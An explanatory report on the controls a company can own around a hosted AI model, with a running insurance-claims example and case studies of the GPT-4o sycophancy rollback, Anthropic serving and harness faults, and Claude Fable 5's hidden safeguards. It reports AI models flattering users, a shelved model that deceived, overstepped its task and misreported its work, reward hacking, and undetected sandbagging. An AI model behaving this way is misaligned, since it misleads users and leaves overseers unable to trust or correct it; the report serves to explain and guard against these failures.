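# Controls a company can own around a hosted AI model: version approval, behaviour contracts, retrieval limits, tool permissions, logs and rollback

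## What a customer of a hosted model can and cannot control

A hosted AI model runs on the servers of its provider or of a cloud company that resells it. The provider trains or serves the model, and the customer is the organisation that builds it into its own work. The customer sends requests over a network and gets answers back, but never receives the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep those numbers and run them unchanged for years, whereas the customer of a hosted model depends on the provider for how each request is processed.

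The running example is an invented insurer whose claims assistant uses a hosted model to read claim files and draft decisions. The assistant can pay claims of up to 500 euros without asking staff. Real insurers already do something similar. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a group of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out the steps of a task) that handles claims for spoiled food in Australia. One agent looks for fraud, another works out the payout, another writes up the result, and a person then makes the payment decision. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the time to process such claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from about seven days to less than one. The company's German pet insurance went further and processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

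### The path of a request

Suppose a claims handler opens a file about a burst pipe and types a question about whether the policy covers the damage, and for how much. The question goes first to the harness, the software between user and model that adds instructions, manages the conversation and runs tools. The harness assembles one long input containing the insurer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, a description of each available tool and some passages from the insurer's documents. To find those passages, the harness searches an index of claim files and policy wordings and copies the best matches into the input, a step called retrieval.

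The harness sends all this to the provider, along with the name of a model. The provider's router passes the request to a machine, and safety classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden content) may examine it. The model computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, sampling software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The provider then returns the answer to the harness, which can check it or discard it before the handler sees anything.

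Tools turn this single trip into a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." To pay a claim, the model outputs a structured request with the name of the payment tool, a claim number and an amount, say 320 euros. Code written by the insurer reads the request and either makes the bank transfer or refuses. It then sends the result to the model in a new request that repeats the earlier messages. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further tool request. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but never the code behind the tool.

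Some tools bypass that software. Anthropic runs its tools for web search, fetching web pages and sandboxed code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually finished by the time the response arrives. The customer can leave these tools switched off or read afterwards what ran, but ordinarily cannot stop an individual call. A provider can also run the harness itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced a public beta of its Agents API, in which customers rent a ready-made harness and OpenAI manages sessions, shortens long conversations and recovers from failures. An insurer that rents one saves a good deal of engineering but gives up a layer it would otherwise control.

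### How training forms behaviour

The provider has already formed most of the model's behaviour by the time the insurer sends its first request. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

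The scores are called reward signals. OpenAI combines many of them, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In April 2025 it added one to GPT-4o based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The weight given to each signal matters, as well as the number of signals. Suppose a provider uses a weighted sum of two signals, correctness and user approval. Answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 0.80 to 0.74, and training pushes the model towards answers like A. If correctness counts for only 60%, B wins by 0.78 to 0.70, and training favours answers that users like more but that are less accurate, even though neither signal has changed.

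The effects of a reward can also spread beyond the situation that the provider designed it for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a minor example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward signal for that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as these mentions increased there during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without it.

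A customer could have noticed the goblins but could not have traced their cause as OpenAI did. OpenAI compared answers from inside the training process, checked how each reward signal had scored them, and later searched the fine-tuning data. Customers have access to none of this. A copy of the weights would not provide it either, because the effect of the reward signals is spread across billions of numbers, with no readable list of what earned a reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company used a written instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool. Any customer can write an instruction like that, but only the provider can remove the reward signal, as OpenAI did for later training.

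### What customer fine-tuning reaches

Some providers let customers do limited training. Google Cloud offers supervised tuning on a customer's examples and preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. It also offers reinforcement tuning with up to 16 weighted reward functions that the customer defines. The insurer could write one that scores a draft high for citing the right policy clause and low for citing the wrong one.

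So a customer can own a reward signal in this limited sense. The training updates only an adapter, a small set of additional numbers used alongside the original weights. It does not let the customer see or remove the provider's earlier reward signals, and it does not change the provider's safety filters or serving software. A customer who writes reward functions also faces the provider's difficulty on a smaller scale. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that if scores on the training data and on the separate validation data diverge, the model may be "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task well.

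Customers can use reinforcement fine-tuning on only a few hosted models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, none of them a leading model. As of June 2026, Microsoft offered the method for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and for GPT-5 by invitation. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* named o4-mini as the only model supported on OpenAI's own platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned version.

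OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning of every kind. It closed the service to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. Google is still adding to its tuning offer. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same month's entries for three newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, do not mention tuning. For an insurer that wants a current top model, tuning is at best an extra that is sometimes available.

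### Who can change each layer

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID stands for one fixed snapshot, and changed weights ship under a new ID. The router, safety classifiers and sampling software around those weights can still change, and these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version. A reader can't tell an alias from a snapshot by looking at the name. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias.

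OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recommends other models for production work. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that had tested either model on photographs of water damage before the fix would have had results for a system it could no longer use.

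| Layer | Who can change it | Does the customer learn of a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider | Usually. Anthropic issues a new ID. A customer on an alias has to watch for announcements that the alias has moved. |
| Serving software | The provider or the cloud company | Sometimes. OpenAI announced the image fix. Anthropic warns that updates happen but promises no notice of each one. |
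| Provider's safety filters | The provider | Sometimes. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring that can stop a conversation. Anthropic counts its classifiers among the parts that can change under a fixed ID. |
| Harness | The customer, or the provider if the customer rents it | Yes for its own. For a rented one it relies on the provider's announcements. |
| Instructions | The customer. In its own products the provider can add more, as OpenAI did in Codex. | Yes for its own. |
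| Retrieval | The customer, for its own documents. The provider, for web search that it runs. | Yes for its own index and access rules. |
| Tools | The customer, for tools that its code runs. The provider, for tools on its servers. | Yes for its own. |
| Records | The customer, for its own logs. The provider, for records of training and serving. | It sees the provider's records only where the provider shares them. |

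For the first three layers, the customer can choose only which version to use and whether to keep using it. Because announcements are incomplete, the customer also needs to repeat its tests even when the model's name has not changed.

### The control plane and its parts

A control plane is the software and procedures that decide which model, data and tools may operate, and under what rules. The term comes from networking. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the forwarding plane, or data plane, which forwards, drops or alters packets, from the control plane, which decides how devices should treat packets and sends them those decisions. A management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. In many older networks, the control software sat inside each router or switch. Software-defined networking separates control from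 forwarding so that a program elsewhere can direct many devices at once. Haleplidis and colleagues trace discussion of this separation to before 1998, in telephone signalling among other places.

In AI, the term "control plane" is used more loosely than in networking and covers much of what network engineers would call management. Cloud companies sell AI control-plane products. For the insurer, the traffic consists of claim files, drafts and payment requests, while the control plane includes the list of approved models, the access rules and the payment limit. Unlike a router, which applies its forwarding table mechanically, a model may not follow a written instruction, depending on how training shaped it. Ordinary software around the model should therefore enforce any rule that the insurer cannot allow to be broken.

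*Version approval* means deciding which model version may answer requests. An approval gate enforces this by blocking any change until set tests pass and a named person accepts it. Replit, whose service builds software with AI, offers a limited commercial example. Administrators at its enterprise customers choose which models staff may use, and the automatic routing that picks a model for each task cannot select one they have disabled. The insurer's approval would likewise have to cover any fallback model, which replaces the requested one in some cases, for instance after a safety filter declines the request.

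The tests come from an *evaluation suite*, the customer's own collection of cases and scoring rules for its own tasks. The insurer might use 400 closed claims on which experienced handlers agreed. Suppose the old version decides 360 of them correctly and the new one decides 370, having corrected 20 old mistakes and made 10 new ones. Each new mistake is a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. If all 10 are wrongly refused claims, the insurer should not approve the new version just because its overall score is higher. The insurer also needs to keep the suite somewhere it controls. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform and for the stored prompts that customers kept with it, and told customers to move their evaluations and prompts elsewhere.

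Once a version is live, a *behaviour contract* applies to each request. It is a written set of conditions on the model's inputs, outputs and actions, precise enough for software to check them and respond to a breach. One condition might require every draft refusal to cite a clause that appears in the customer's policy. If a draft fails the check, the harness holds it back and sends the claim to a person.

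*Retrieval enforcement* limits the documents given to the model to those the user is entitled to read. A motor insurance handler should not receive a summary of someone's medical file just because the search index ranked it highly. The insurer has to check access before the text enters the model's input, because after that it would be relying on the model not to reveal the text.

A *tool permission* limits which operations an agent can carry out, on what and for how long, and it is enforced outside the model. If the instructions say "never pay more than 500 euros", the model may still request a larger payment. If the payment service enforces the same limit, it rejects a request for 5,000 euros whatever the model has written. A cap on each payment would still allow four payments of 400 euros on one claim, so the service also has to add up what it has already paid on that claim.

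The *audit log* records the model version, the instructions, the documents retrieved, each tool request and its result, and who approved what. Without it, the insurer could not work out months later why the assistant refused a particular claim.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier approved release. To do this, the insurer needs a release manifest, which lists everything that determined the release's behaviour: model version, settings, instructions, document index, tools and behaviour contract. If the insurer restores the old model but keeps instructions it rewrote for the new one, it is running a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback also works only while the provider still serves the old version. Recovering money that the assistant paid on claims in the meantime is a separate task.

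## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release check that passed and a rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days of the update's release, users were complaining that the assistant praised almost anything they told it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it had even supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas". This fault is usually called sycophancy, and OpenAI uses the term for more than flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

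OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and most of the results were good. On 2 May it published an account of the tests and why they missed the problem.

### What changed in training

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, it repeats the later stages of training. Its staff try out many small adjustments separately, combine them into a single candidate model and evaluate it. The April candidate changed how the model used feedback from users, memory (details that ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

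One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can weaken the primary one without anyone deciding to do so. For example, if the primary signal has 80 of 100 points of weight and the provider adds a new signal worth 25, the primary signal's share of the total drops from 80% to 64%.

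Those weights are invented, since OpenAI didn't give any. It also didn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's hard to know how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI first tested the candidate with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

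OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI's researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of this work had yet become a test that a release had to pass, so the company had no measurement that would show when a model broke the rule against sycophancy.

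Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. A model could do well on these tests and still be sycophantic, because someone who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan is not malicious and has not requested anything forbidden. OpenAI was extending its evaluations to hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but had used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

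Experts inside the company also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. It tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

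That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up and the A/B test also counted thumbs-ups. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the test. The insurer could make the same mistake by asking claims handlers to rate drafts. A handler who already suspects fraud may give a high rating to a draft that agrees, whether or not the claim file supports it.

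### Why the launch went ahead

The update scored well, but some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It concluded that the testers' impressions had pointed to a problem its other measurements missed.

Employees gave a more critical account in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which refers to the candidate by its internal name, HH. Four employees recalled that users preferred HH's responses in testing and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees remembered the team opening a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT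 more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

In both versions, the people who were worried could not stop the release, but the versions differ on how specific their warning was. If the testers only had a vague sense that something was wrong, the missing evaluation explains most of the failure, since a sycophancy score might have quantified their unease. If a whole team had already identified the problem, a score would have helped less, because the company would have known what was wrong and launched anyway, giving the objection less weight than the metrics.

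The insurer's named approver needs the authority to refuse a version that has passed every test, for example because three senior handlers dislike how readily it agrees with them.

### Five days in ChatGPT

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April. That Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that there were no new benchmark results, because OpenAI considered the improvements hard to quantify. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the changes. It had expected users to find the update fairly subtle.

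OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places ahead of each conversation. This reduced much of the harm quickly, since changing the prompt does not involve changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

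Even with full access to the model and staff watching it all weekend, OpenAI needed about three days after the rollout ended to decide on a rollback, and another day to carry it out. The rollback also restored the older model's faults. According to The Decoder, OpenAI went back to the March version, which had its own problems with sycophancy.

### Which customers received the update

OpenAI's statements describe both the update and the rollback as changes to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Companies that build a model into their own software normally use the API, the interface through which programs send requests. Neowin reported on release day that developers could not yet get the new version there.

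A customer using a dated API version was therefore almost certainly unaffected. OpenAI did not say this outright, but it follows from how the company released the update and from dated versions being fixed snapshots.

Customers using the alias chatgpt-4o-latest were less well protected. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that OpenAI had moved this alias to the March update soon after ChatGPT received it. There is no sign that the April update reached the alias before OpenAI withdrew it. If OpenAI had kept the update in ChatGPT for longer, it might well have moved the alias again, and an insurer using the alias would have had a more agreeable claims assistant without changing its own software. These customers already had the March version, with the sycophancy that The Decoder describes.

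Later style changes did reach the API, so API customers can't assume that changes to ChatGPT's personality will stay in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* on 28 May 2026 that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, intended to make responses more natural and easier to read, applied to both ChatGPT and the API. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI also moved the alias chat-latest to a newer ChatGPT model.

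OpenAI also retires models from ChatGPT and the API at different times. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available in the API, so a company's software could keep using the model after its staff lost access in ChatGPT.

### What was in the customer's hands

Before the update, a customer's most useful precaution was to build on a dated version and decide for itself when to move. It could also test for sycophancy. The insurer might give the model the same burst-pipe claim twice, once with a note that the handler expects to pay and once with a note that the handler expects to refuse. If the decision changes with the note, the model is following the handler rather than the evidence. A small set of such pairs would have measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not.

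Companies whose staff used ChatGPT directly had fewer options once the update arrived. They could tell staff to stop relying on it for judgements, or add custom instructions asking for criticism. These instructions could reduce the harm, as OpenAI's own change to the system prompt did.

Only OpenAI could restore the old model in ChatGPT, train a corrected one or add a sycophancy test to its release process. No customer had a say in whether the April candidate launched. A customer pinned to a dated model version could only decline the update, but that was enough in this case.

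### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour before each launch, and said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release. It also promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the process, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and their known limitations.

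By 2026 the problem had grown, because models were carrying out long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that the company had trained for such tasks and given to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

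OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, much more broadly than it had checked the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation that could block a model before the company's own staff used it. (Alignment means that a model acts as its developer and users intend, including when nobody is checking each step.) OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

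On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had intended it for ChatGPT and Codex. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

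Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds a related failure, that the model did not always accurately report what it had done. The fault was tied to the persistence OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

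In the insurer's case, a persistent model might finish more claims, but it might also work around the payment limit and then report that it had followed the rules.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's process had changed. In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, and seventeen months later deception helped to stop a flagship release. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept the rest of its promise. Deception and unauthorised actions are easier to treat as safety problems than an ingratiating personality, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful besides its promise. Beaumont noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, with the industry under new pressure to answer for misuse of its models.

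OpenAI has since described more of the process. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, places alignment tests and close monitoring at the point when OpenAI's own staff begin using a model, before outside customers receive it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. It also discusses the problem that a model may recognise an evaluation. Earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a related weakness. OpenAI's monitors could miss the model's deliberate underperformance when OpenAI had instructed it to underperform.

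After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited about seven weeks for the next Astra model. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates GPT-6.2 Astra's arrival in the API to 18 November. GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the same series, was available there by 8 October. An insurer that had scheduled its upgrade for October would have needed its existing version to keep working until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived.

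## Claude from August 2025 to August 2026: changes in behaviour under an unchanged model name

Customers who had pinned a dated version of GPT-4o could ignore the April 2025 update. But pinning fixes only the weights, and an answer also depends on the servers, harness and safety filters around them. Anthropic changed all three for its Claude models between August 2025 and August 2026, sometimes by accident, while the model names stayed the same. It later explained the changes in enough detail for readers to work out which ones a customer could have noticed.

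### Serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping faults made some answers worse in late summer 2025.

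The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window. (A token is a fragment of text, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once.) Anthropic says misrouted requests got worse answers but does not explain why. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

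The harm was uneven because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. One claims handler could have had a whole conversation with a badly configured server while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message.

On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API, and a performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code came back with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

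The compiler fault was harder to see. Before the sampling software picks the next token, it discards the unlikely candidates. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software compares candidates across many chips. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. (A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip.) Two parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes discarded that token.

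Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and, believing it had fixed the cause, took out the workaround. Removing it exposed a different fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method could return entirely wrong results, depending on how many requests the servers were processing together and how engineers had configured the model. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It rolled back the new code and switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

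A fault like this can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving it fluent. Suppose a draft has reached the words "this damage is", and the model gives "covered" a probability of 92% and "excluded" 5%. If the software loses the top candidate, the handler will probably read "this damage is excluded".

Customers' exposure depended heavily on where they bought the model. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's API in the worst hour, 0.18% on Bedrock at its peak and fewer than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The other two faults did not reach Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September and finished the rollout to its own platforms and Vertex AI on 16 September, but the rollout to Bedrock was still incomplete when the postmortem came out.

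Anthropic already checked for this kind of change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by its engineers, and it released new software to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It can still pass a coding task after producing one bad token if it corrects the error. Testing a correctly configured server also can't detect that the router is sending live traffic to a different one. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

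Users had been complaining since early August. Their reports looked like ordinary complaints at first, and then like random degradation, because each fault had its own symptoms and occurred at a different rate on each platform. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or time of day, and its explanation is consistent with that, but a customer who saw only the answers could not have told a fault from a deliberate cut in quality.

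### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next episode came from changes to Anthropic's own harness, not to the servers or the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three such changes, which affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API. An insurer would therefore have been exposed if it had built its claims assistant on the Agent SDK, but not if it called the same model from its own harness.

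On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The harness sends this setting with each request to control how much the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message and later added reminders that users could choose another level, but most kept the default and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

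The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money when someone returned to an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that it has a record of why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The model continued the task with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the provider from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

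That bug had got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later ran its code review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the surrounding repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

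On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

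A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points, the model would decide 12 fewer of the insurer's 400 closed test claims correctly. Two independent runs of an unchanged model that gets 90% right would typically differ by about two points by chance. The insurer would learn more from counting the individual claims that the model used to get right and now gets wrong than from comparing total scores.

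The customer can make some of these decisions itself, by setting the effort level instead of accepting a default and by keeping its instructions and conversation history under version control. When it rents the harness, it depends on the settings the provider exposes and on its own records, such as the session logs that the chip maker AMD analysed.

### Visible fallback and hidden weakening in Claude Fable 5

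Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations, but with additional safety classifiers. When these detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests.

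According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when the API blocked a request to Fable 5, it returned a reason and did not switch models unless the developer had opted in to automatic fallback. Developers could also retry the request on another model themselves.

Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently, in a way users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage of the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, without falling back to another model, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. The passage named three methods: prompt modification, which changes the model's input; steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal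 calculations to push them in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights.

The hidden safeguard and the rerouting safeguard were separate, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* combined them when it reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted such requests to a lesser model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, distinguishes them, and her account agrees with the passage that Willison quotes.

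Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations had each sent an average amount of traffic, including all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would make the share lower but still far above 0.03%.

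Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. According to Goldman, the critics all expect a tool to either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't.

Anthropic defended hiding the safeguard in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives. The argument has some force against someone trying to get round the filter, but the secrecy also makes honest customers' tests unreliable.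 A chip designer comparing models would have blamed a poor answer on Fable 5's ability, with no way of learning that Anthropic had limited it.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests on AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for refusing them. The system card's changelog records the change on 11 June. Anthropic kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

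### Filters that moved after the launch

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A customer that tested Fable 5 on such work in June was using a stricter system under the same name in July.

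For biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the restrictions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about health. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts on harmless uses, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products in testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to Opus 5.

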